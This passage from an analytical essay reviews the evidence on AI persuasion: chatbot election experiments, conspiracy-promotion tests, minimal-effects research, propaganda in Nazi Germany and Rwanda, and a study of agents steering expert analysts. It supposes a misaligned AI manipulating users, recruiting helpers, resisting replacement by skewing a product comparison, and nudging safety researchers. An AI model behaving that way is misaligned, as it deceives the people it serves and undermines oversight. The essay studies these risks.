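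Falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. David Rand, a co-author of the study, said lies are not more compelling than truth (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of good ones. In one test, the researchers told a model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

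### Voters during real elections

People seldom think about many of the policy questions in these studies, so a presidential election is a harder test. Before the 2024 American election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 people exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025).

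Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, that is roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the two previous elections.

The effects were larger when the team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that opposition voters moved by 10 points or more in many cases. Effects also reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. One likely reason is that Americans had already heard much more about Trump than about psychedelics. If so, a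 misaligned AI could most easily influence people on new questions, such as how to treat AI systems.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. This warning was not enough to prevent persuasion. The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, but those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

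About a third of the effect on Americans remained after a month. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues similarly found that 36% to 42% remained. In the contests with expert humans, most of the effect had gone after five to ten months. An AI that relied on conversations like these would have to keep renewing its influence or make its requests soon afterwards. None of the election experiments measured how people voted.

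### Persuading people of false things

If true claims were naturally more convincing, an AI that wanted to mislead people would be at a disadvantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. Fact-checks classed 91% of the theories as false.

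The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it, and the sizes of these effects were not significantly different. The ordinary version behaved almost the same way and promoted the theories just as readily, so its safeguards made little difference.

Arguing for the truth did have an advantage in two respects. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. People were also more cautious about supporting the theory in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory cut the share of people who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share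 by at most 9 points. Someone who privately comes to believe an AI may therefore still hesitate to campaign for it.

Corrections worked well. After the AI misled participants, the researchers told them what had happened, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But these participants got the correction immediately, from researchers who had a full record of the lies, whereas someone an AI misled in private might not find out for months.

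Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments also cut the increase in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, and the model was still about as good at lowering belief. In about 15% of conversations it failed to argue for the theory, often arguing against it instead. In the rest it still persuaded some people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context. Developers can use such an instruction to make an obedient model less misleading, but it offers little protection against a model that ignores its instructions in pursuit of its own goal.

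Newer models varied widely when researchers told them to argue for the theories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points among people who talked with it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. This difference suggests that refusal depends on the developer's choices and does not come automatically with a more capable model.

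People had trouble telling when an AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, before participants learned of the deception, their trust in AI rose whether the AI had argued for or against the conspiracy, and it rose slightly more when the AI had argued for it. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. An AI could therefore mislead someone and leave them more likely to believe what it says next.

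### Beyond a paid conversation

In all these studies the researchers supplied the audience. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid about £12 an hour to the people being persuaded, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes reading political arguments from a stranger. The experiments therefore support the claim that an AI can persuade people, but not the separate claim that it can reach enough of the right people, which can be more expensive than persuading them.

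Most of the people being persuaded had only one conversation about a given issue, and they heard only one side. In an election, or in an argument about whether to shut down an AI, opponents would respond and could use their own AI systems. The human persuaders were also at a disadvantage because they were strangers, whereas someone would probably consult a colleague or spouse before taking a serious risk on an AI's behalf.

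The experiments mainly measured opinions, so they are better evidence that an AI could talk someone into leaving it alone than that it could recruit an active helper. But the paid volunteers had no time to check 37 claims in 14 minutes, whereas the auditors an AI would most need to convince can stop the conversation, look at the system's records and ask a colleague.

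## Why mass persuasion often fails

Political campaigns hire skilled persuaders and have strong reasons to learn what works, yet researchers who measure the results usually find small effects or none. Sceptics about AI persuasion cite this record as evidence that people are hard to convince, hard to reach, and quick to return to their earlier views. These are separate obstacles, so an AI could overcome one and still fail because of another.

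### People are hard to convince

Political scientists use the term "minimal effects" for the finding that campaigns and media change few settled political views. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, argued that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. They pooled 40 field experiments, in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and not others, and found an average effect of zero. They then ran nine more experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact about tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero. The magazine Mother Jones attributed this to party labels, which now influence voters so strongly that nothing else a campaign tries makes much difference.

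Some voters can respond to persuasion even when the average effect is zero. Working America, a canvassing group, ran early experiments to identify these voters and then concentrated on them. In one state, according to Kalla and Broockman, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition.

Advertisements have slightly more effect when people have to watch them. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week, participants watched either real campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, chosen at random. The campaign advertisements moved ratings of a candidate by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a 0–100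 scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The researchers then looked for circumstances in which advertisements worked much better, comparing Democrats with Republicans, contested states with safe ones, and attacks with positive messages. They found no large effects anywhere. One of their four statistical tests detected more variation than chance would produce, but only slightly more. The largest positive result for any single week was 0.43, a figure corrected in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. That is almost nine times the average, and if the researchers had published only that week's experiment, the advertisement would have seemed exceptionally effective.

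The AI experiments fit this pattern, since chatbots changed people's opinions of Trump and Harris far less than opinions on less familiar questions.

### Why people are not more gullible

Dan Sperber and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), named the mental checks people use to judge how far to trust a speaker and a claim. People consider whether the speaker is competent and means well, and whether the claim fits what they already believe.

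The argument that humans must have checks on what they believe is evolutionary. If our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, speakers would have gained by lying to them. Listeners would then have done better to ignore everyone, and communication would have died out. People still listen to one another, so listeners must have been able to reject enough lies to make listening worthwhile. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier applies this reasoning to propaganda and advertising. He argues that most attempts at mass persuasion fail, and that the ones that seem to succeed mostly tell people what they were already inclined to accept.

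This argument shows only that listening benefited people on average when they knew each other and could punish liars. People may still miss some lies, and their checks may work less well on software. Vigilance is likely to be weakest when a listener has no earlier view to compare with the claim, cannot check it, and trusts the speaker.

The evidence on people without an existing view is mixed. The chatbots had larger effects on unfamiliar questions, which suggests that such people are easier to persuade. But the advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested were no more persuasive in the primaries, when voters should have known less about the candidates, than in the general election. Trump and Clinton may already have been too famous for this to be a good test. Races for minor offices would be a better test, and voters told NPR in *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to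 vote* (2026) that they use chatbots to research those races, which get little news coverage.

Someone who asks a chatbot when voter registration closes usually has no prior answer to check the reply against. In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline or a required step (NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). Anthropic, whose Claude made many of the errors, objected that some safeguards may have been inactive in the tests. The nonprofit replied that Claude had given comparable answers through its ordinary website. The errors were accidental, and the researchers did not measure how many voters believed them, but a deliberately false deadline would look just as plausible.

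Trust makes the other two weaknesses worse, because a user who has found an assistant reliable on everyday questions has less reason to look for a second source.

### People are hard to reach

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A message must first reach a person and hold their attention (exposure), and then convince them (acceptance). Most AI experiments measure only acceptance, because researchers pay for the exposure.

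In two experiments with more than 10,000 Americans, Chen and colleagues found that Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates. (Newer models did better than videos, as the previous section described.) To estimate what it would cost to get people to talk to a chatbot outside an experiment, the researchers bought advertisements from Meta, some of which offered $1 for a conversation, and worked out the price of recruiting people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies.

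| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated maximum number persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500 |
| Chatbot, through Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000 |
| Chatbot, through Meta without a reward | $3.68 | $74 | Not estimated |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 in a month |

Chen and colleagues assumed that each chatbot conversation would have a lasting effect of 5 percentage points. Winning one extra supporter would then take 20 conversations, which would cost about $48 at $2.39 each. For the YouTube advertisement, they cut the 5-point effect to 1% of its size, because YouTube viewers don't have to pay attention as people in an experiment do. The resulting effect of 0.05 points would mean one extra supporter for every 2,000 views, which would cost $100 at $0.05 per view.

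At these prices, 100,000 votes would cost $4.8–7.4 million with chatbots and $10 million with ordinary advertising. But the campaign could not win that many votes with chatbots, because Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and even if half of American adults saw the advertisement on Meta, the two methods together would win about 62,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising would win fewer, but a campaign can run longer and also buy television time.

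The chatbots' price advantage also depends heavily on the assumption that only 1% of a video's effect would survive outside the experiment. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign professionals Chen and colleagues asked, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbots would be roughly seven to ten times as expensive. Chen and colleagues chose the low figure because field experiments usually find tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. However, they generously assumed that the chatbots would lose none of their effect outside the experiment. They also counted each person who came to agree with a policy as a vote, although that person might not vote differently as a result.

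Campaigns that used chatbots in the 2026 midterm elections also struggled to get people to talk. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, from CBS News, reports that the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million text messages, which led to about 35,000 conversations, a rate of just over 1%. In Chen and colleagues' rewarded advertisement on Meta, about 0.9% of the people who saw it wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

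Even when people do talk to a chatbot, it may persuade them no better than a cheaper method. In a 2026 trial on the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that can cause cervical cancer, chatbots did no better than leaflets. This conflicts with the finding by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues that talking with a model changed political opinions much more than reading a message from it. The results may differ because people treat medical decisions differently from policy questions.

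The problem of exposure is much smaller for an assistant that people already use. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. One West Virginian told NPR that he had spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT, without anyone paying to reach him. But he chose the subject, and he would soon become suspicious of an assistant that kept raising its own political cause while he was planning meals.

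### People return to their earlier views

Chen and colleagues surveyed the participants in their first experiment again after five weeks, and about two-thirds responded. Support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants was about 13 points higher than in the control group right after the chatbot conversation or the video, and about 5 points higher in the second survey. The chatbot's effect on the average of three related questions lasted better, with 57% remaining. The video's effect faded at almost the same rate, so the fading does not seem to be specific to AI.

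Kalla and Broockman found a similar pattern in real campaigns. As Mother Jones described their results, advertising a few months before an election looked promising at first, but its effect had worn off by Election Day.

People forget arguments and hear opposing ones. Views might last longer where nobody can argue the other side, as under a dictatorship that controls the radio, or if the persuader keeps talking. Chen and colleagues tested only one conversation per person, but they expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow to trust them and become attached to them. A campaign has to pay for each new contact, whereas an assistant that someone consults every morning can repeat its message at almost no cost.

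### Where the effects should have appeared

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for the effects of AI persuasion in elections and on social media and concluded that laboratory results suggesting AI can out-argue professional persuaders do not carry over to the real world.

His first example is the 2026 midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The strategists NPR interviewed for *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) did not think the advertisements had made much difference. One blamed the advertisements' absurdity. In a typical example, well-known left-wing politicians in bronze armour hide inside a Trojan horse and plot to take over Michigan. A Texan voter remembered thinking that the AI advertisements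 he saw were clearly fake, but recalled nothing else about them.

These are impressions, and nobody in the article had measured the advertisements' effects. A candidate who lost might have lost by more without them. The advertisements are also a poor test of whether an AI can argue, because the campaigns used AI mainly to illustrate familiar attacks.

Tadepalli also notes that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI advertising had won voters over late in the campaign, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. This is evidence against a huge effect but doesn't rule out a modest one. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. If those conversations moved support by 5 points among the people who replied, support among all targeted voters would shift by less than 0.1 points (0.017 × 5), which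 is too small to detect when polls are off by four points.

His other main example is foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely a campaign spreads. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and clumsy operations are easier to catch than those whose posts sound like they came from ordinary people.

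Others draw milder conclusions from the same gap. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks the difficulty of winning people's attention and shifting views they already hold will limit AI for the foreseeable future. Linch, who defines persuasion broadly, puts AI's ability between a typical person's and a typical professional's. He gives more weight to his impression of the real world than to the experiments, though he thinks the experiments may understate what AI can do because researchers have to follow ethical rules. In a covert experiment on Reddit, AI accounts that lied about who they were seem to have changed more minds than almost all human users did.

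Some effects may be real but hard to notice. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that a fake video of a politician behaving badly can leave viewers with negative feelings about the politician even if they know it is fake. Coppock said in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that the small effects he found could still decide a close election.

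Campaigns have also had little time to learn how to use AI-generated advertisements, on which they spent almost nothing in the 2024 elections. Spending was more than 3,000 times higher in the 2026 midterms (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). A Republican strategist told NPR that future advertisements would target individuals according to their online behaviour and become more effective. Such targeting may help less than he expects, since tailoring arguments to the individual added very little in the largest experiment on AI persuasion. Campaigns seem more likely to improve by making better use of conversation.

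A misaligned AI might not need to move public opinion. Suppose one user in 10,000 became devoted to its cause and everyone else was unaffected. Even if each convert moved from 0 to 100 on an opinion scale, the average would rise by only 0.01 points, which would count as no effect in every study in this section. But one in 10,000 of 121 million daily users is about 12,000 people. The proportion is invented, and the converts would be useful only if some of them could do what the AI needed. The minimal-effects research is therefore strong evidence against an AI winning over most of a country, but much weaker evidence against it recruiting a few helpers.

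## What propaganda achieved in dictatorships and genocides

People who think propaganda is powerful usually have dictatorships in mind, where the government can silence opponents who would be free to answer it in a democracy. Researchers have tested how powerful propaganda was in Nazi Germany and Rwanda, using election results, court records and surveys. Some of the effects they found were much larger than those of ordinary political campaigns, but Hitler's famous speeches won him hardly any votes.

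Propaganda can lead people to take part in persecution in two ways. It can convert them, making them hate people they did not hate before. It can also coordinate and license people who were already willing, by letting them know that others will join in and that nobody will punish them. An AI that could convert people could gain supporters who had no prior sympathy for its aims, while one that could only coordinate and license would have to find people who already wanted something similar and convince them that they were safe and not alone.

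### German radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, claimed in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) tests this claim using two sudden changes in what German stations broadcast. The stations avoided politics until 1929, when the democratic governments of the Weimar Republic began using radio to promote themselves and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. The second change came when Hitler, who had never had access to radio, became chancellor on 30 January 1933. He spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

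The researchers compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with stronger and weaker radio signals, after adjusting for differences such as population and earlier voting. Comparing people who bought radios with people who didn't would have been misleading, because the two groups differed in other ways. The researchers calculated each district's signal strength from the terrain and the transmitters' position and power. Reception had no detectable effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical, which suggests that the adjustments worked.

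Radio cost the Nazis votes while their opponents controlled it and won them votes after they took it over. Researchers estimate that without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. The 2.9-point difference in 1933 is about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932.

Weimar radio seems to have been more persuasive than Nazi radio. It convinced an estimated 36.8% of its audience not to vote for extremist parties in 1930, while Nazi radio convinced 9.8% of its audience to vote for the Nazis in 1933. Both estimates are based on four voters listening per subscription. But the Nazis had less time, aimed their campaign at poor workers who seldom owned a radio, and had a harder task, since it is easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it.

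These votes don't show whether anyone came to believe in Nazism. By March 1933 the Nazis had arrested Communist leaders and suspended most civil liberties, so some listeners may have just backed the winning side. Adena and colleagues also attribute 58% of the party's new members in the first months of Nazi radio to the broadcasts, but people might join a party that runs the state to get a job or stay out of trouble.

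To separate conversion from licensing, the researchers studied the period after the Nazis had consolidated power. On average, a signal one standard deviation stronger increased deportations of Jews from a city by 21% and antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* by 22%. The deportations mostly followed denunciations by other Germans. The effects were about three times as large in cities where people had massacred Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350, which the researchers used as a sign of long-standing antisemitism. In cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no massacre, a stronger signal reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%.

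Adena and colleagues argue that licensing alone cannot explain this reversal. Telling people that they may denounce their neighbours might have no effect where nobody wants to, but it shouldn't make denunciations rarer. They conclude that the broadcasts changed some people's minds, in one direction or the other. The deportation result could also be explained by hostile broadcasts warning Jews and their friends of the danger, which would have led more Jews to flee or hide. But that would not explain why people wrote fewer letters, so the argument that some people really changed their minds is fairly good.

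### Hitler's speeches

Between March 1927 and March 1933, Hitler made 455 public appearances before a total of at least 4.5 million people. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) estimated how many votes these appearances won. Hitler favoured large towns, where his party tended to do worse, so the study matched each county he visited with one that he had been about equally likely to visit but hadn't, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in each. It excluded other counties near his venues, since people there could have travelled to hear him.

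Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's speeches were within one percentage point of zero. The only clearly positive effect on his vote came in the presidential runoff of April 1932, which he lost to President Hindenburg. The government had cut the campaign to six days. Hitler hired a plane and spoke 21 times, while Hindenburg did not campaign in person. According to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise*, the speeches won him one or two extra percentage points in places where he held rallies.

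This method can only detect differences between places. If the speeches made the whole party look energetic, or raised money that it spent everywhere, both groups of counties would have benefited and the comparison would have missed the effect. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that hearing a gifted speaker was enough to win over a town. In the 1930 election, the visits were associated with a 2.4 percentage point fall in turnout, which seems to have hurt mainly the Communists. Selb and Munzert connect this fall with Nazi violence against opponents around campaign events. If they are right, the rallies worked partly by frightening people.

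### Children who grew up under the Nazis

Beliefs that survive the fall of a regime are better evidence of conversion, because the regime can no longer reward or protect anyone for holding them. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys of Germans' attitudes to Jews from 1996 and 2006. It counted people as committed antisemites if they answered 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale to three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

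Germans born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than other Germans, among whom the rate was 3.6%. The youngest of them were about six when the war ended. Men born in the 1920s did not show the same increase in extreme views, possibly because many of the most fanatical had volunteered for military units with very high casualties.

The effect was larger where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914. In a simple version of the researchers' model, being born in the 1930s added about 4.8 points where those parties had won no votes and about 8.1 points where they had won 10%. Unlike the radio broadcasts, indoctrinating children therefore seems to have worked even without much local prejudice to build on.

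Voigtländer and Voth think schools and the Hitler Youth made Germans born in the 1930s more antisemitic. The official Hitler Youth training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to race. The number of radios, cinema seats and party members in a town did not predict how much more antisemitic its 1930s generation became. But Voigtländer and Voth reach their conclusion by ruling out other causes, since the Nazis changed schools everywhere and left no unaffected towns for comparison. People born in the 1930s also shared a childhood of war and defeat, which could have affected their views. Roughly nine in ten of them did not meet the definition of a committed antisemite.

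Radio thus affected what people did in the 1930s, but had no detectable effect on what the children of that decade believed sixty years later. One explanation is that broadcasts mostly prompted adults to act on views they already held, while years of schooling gave children new ones. But the studies measured radio access differently and covered different generations, so they cannot show whether this explanation is right.

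### Hate radio in Rwanda

In April 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority seized the government and began a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority. By July, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians had killed at least 500,000 Tutsis. A popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called Tutsis cockroaches and urged Hutus to kill them. It also made clear that the government would not punish people for killing Tutsis or taking their property.

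In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the violence the radio station RTLM caused. Rwanda's hills blocked the signal to some villages, so which villages could hear it was partly a matter of luck. He compared reception in each village with the number of people later prosecuted there for violence. About 509,000 people were prosecuted across the country.

"Propaganda and Conflict: Evidence from the Rwandan Genocide" found that a one-standard-deviation increase in coverage by RTLM, a radio station that called for genocide, raised participation by 12–13%. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect, so radio in general was not the cause. The paper attributed about 51,000 participants nationwide to RTLM, or 10% of the total. About 22,000 of them belonged to or helped militias, and some 16,000 of those joined because of coverage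 in neighbouring villages. The paper found no such spread between villages among civilians acting outside the militias.

The 10% figure is open to dispute. It depends on where people could receive RTLM, which is a poor guide to who listened if few villagers had radios or if people walked to the next village to hear one. The court records give only totals for the whole genocide, so researchers cannot tell from them whether broadcasts started the killing in a village or encouraged killers who had already begun.

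Interviews with perpetrators, including those by the political scientist Scott Straus, point to local pressure. According to Yanagizawa-Drott, they suggest that RTLM persuaded a few influential people, who then recruited others face to face. This fits his finding about militias, but it means that a man who joined because an armed neighbour came to his door counts towards the 51,000 participants attributed to RTLM if the neighbour had been listening, even though the broadcasts may not have persuaded the man himself.

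RTLM's share of the deaths could also be higher than its 10% share of participants. Militias and other armed groups were a small minority of the perpetrators but probably did most of the killing, and by the same estimate, RTLM accounted for more than a quarter of militia participation. Even so, most participants would have taken part without the station.

The study also does not show how many people RTLM converted. The court records do not distinguish between a villager who came to believe that Tutsis were plotting against him and one who learned that he could take his neighbour's land without being punished.

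### Which conditions an AI could reproduce

Control over information made a large difference in Germany. Radio worked against the Nazis and then for them, depending on who ran it, and Hitler's speeches helped him most when his opponent hardly campaigned. A chatbot controls only its own answers, and its users can read a newspaper or ask a rival chatbot. But a source can become dominant by being useful. In Rwanda, RTLM broadcast news on the morning after the president's assassination, while the government's station apparently played only classical music. An AI that seemed to be the only source with answers in a crisis could become dominant in the same way for a while. Stopping its developers and the authorities from broadcasting warnings would be much harder, and the Weimar example suggests that such warnings could be effective.

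An AI would also need existing prejudices or grievances to work with, but it has an advantage over radio in reaching only the people who hold them. A station sends everyone the same message and risks alienating people who dislike it, as Nazi radio apparently did in less antisemitic cities. A chatbot learns about its users from what they tell it, so it could raise its cause only with those likely to welcome it. The gain would come mainly from choosing the audience, since tailoring the argument seems to add little. An AI might also look for anxious people. Nazi radio had about twice the effect on deportations and letters in places with unusually unequal land ownership. Adena and colleagues interpret this as a sign that economic anxiety makes people easier to persuade, but land ownership in 1895 is a very indirect measure of anxiety.

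Force is the hardest condition for an AI to supply. RTLM could credibly promise that killers would go unpunished because the army and government were killing Tutsis themselves. An AI has no police or army, so an engineer would have good reason to doubt its promise that nobody would punish him for breaking a security rule. This obstacle would largely disappear if a government or a company's leadership backed the AI, because its messages would then carry their authority.

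A misaligned AI could easily expose people to propaganda for years, since many already talk to chatbots every day. But developers often replace their models, and a new model might not share the old one's aims. Smaller effects do not require long exposure, as the five-week radio campaign of 1933 showed.

Children may be the most susceptible audience. If a school system relied on one AI tutor, the tutor could present the same slant to every pupil for a decade. But teachers in Nazi schools could punish pupils, and the Hitler Youth surrounded them with others who were learning the same things. An AI tutor would have no such power to punish and no such youth group, and parents could read what it wrote. It would also have to wait years for its pupils to reach positions where they could help it, which would be too late for an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon.

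### Common knowledge

A broadcast also lets its listeners know that other people are listening. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose 100 workers want to strike, but each will do so only if they expect at least 50 others to join. If an organiser privately tells each of them to strike at noon, they may all stay at their desks, because nobody knows who else got the message. If the organiser announces it over the canteen loudspeaker, each worker sees the others hear it, and they may all leave, even if the announcement changes nobody's opinion of the strike.

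Genocidal radio could work in the same way. Yanagizawa (2009), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, an early version of the Rwandan study, modelled RTLM as a public signal about the value of joining the violence. In the 2012 version, Yanagizawa-Drott argued that mass media could increase participation by helping people coordinate, in addition to any effect of the broadcasts' content.

Private conversations with a chatbot lack this effect. Even if an AI gave a million users the same message on the same evening, each would see only their own conversation. The AI could tell a user that thousands of others had agreed to act, but the user would have to take its word for it, and anyone who worried about acting alone would want better proof.

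An AI could get around this by introducing sympathetic users to one another or encouraging them to post in public, but either would make its campaign easier to detect. Common knowledge matters less when helpers can act separately. For example, one person can rent a server for an AI and another can collect a package without knowing about each other, because the AI can keep track of both jobs.

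## Covert steering through everyday AI assistants

Covert steering happens when an AI assistant influences its user in pursuit of a hidden aim while doing the task she gave it. A private conversation gives the assistant a good opportunity to do this unnoticed, although it can't show the user that others will join in. A user who thinks she is getting help with a spreadsheet, for example, has little reason to be on guard.

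In an open argument, the speaker admits what it wants. Advertising is usually open too, since a shopper who sees the word "Sponsored" knows that somebody paid. A chatbot steers covertly if it promotes a product without saying so. Unintended bias is harder to distinguish from covert steering. A model might recommend one statistical method because that method appeared more often in its training data, and this would influence the user as much as a deliberate nudge. A single answer looks the same in both cases, but the bias persists whatever its consequences, while an assistant with a hidden aim would drop the recommendation once it stopped serving that aim.

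Suppose a manager asks her company's AI assistant to compare itself with a rival product that might replace it. If the assistant had a hidden aim of staying in use, it could report all the rival's failures and leave out some of its own. It could set up the spreadsheet to put the whole cost of switching in the first year, a default that few people would think to change. It could summarise forty staff complaints about it as "some early frustrations", or draft the memo that presents its case to the board under the manager's name. She could check any of this, but checking all of it would take up the time the assistant was meant to save.

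### Expert analysts

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts notice this kind of influence. They asked 50 professional analysts to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to estimate how much an advice programme helped farms and then recommend expanding or ending it. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the researchers wanted to know whether experts make the important decisions in such work or defer to their agents.

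The analysis involved four choices between defensible options. One was whether to measure crops per hectare or per dollar spent, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*. A coin flip decided which option each agent favoured, and the analysts didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

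The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that analysts who had taken a side before the agent gave its view switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. When the researchers later asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

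The agent also argued for a final recommendation, with less success. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. This difference could be due to chance. The main analysis gave a p-value of 0.069, and TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that this came from a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one.

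However, the agent may have influenced the recommendation earlier. By the time the analysts made the recommendation, they had an estimate to compare with the cooperative's target of 3–4% higher productivity, and the agent had already influenced how they calculated that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the options that the coin flips had assigned for the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the most common one. An AI could therefore leave the conclusion to a human and still have a good chance of getting the one it wanted.

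TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's judgement. That is fair for any single choice, since an analyst with no reason to prefer either measure loses little by taking advice. But an agent with an aim could recommend the option that suited it in all four choices, and each recommendation would still be defensible. The researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences, so the influence may be weaker in ordinary work. They also registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started, though that can hardly explain a gap as large as 86% against 50%.

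According to *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, expertise did not reliably protect the analysts. The study included 50 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from expertise.

Deferring to the agent may also have been sensible. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 3 of the 50 analysts made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of another 11 who chose to work without an agent. Those 11 had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the difference. But people would trust a misaligned agent just as much if it did good work.

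People sometimes defer to bad advice as well. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When an AI gave them deliberately wrong suggestions, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the problem only slightly.

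Herdağdelen and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI safety research, where AI agents already run experiments and analyse results. A misaligned agent could nudge a safety team towards whichever method made a model look harmless. If several teams used the same agent, they might all reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### Shoppers and hidden sponsors

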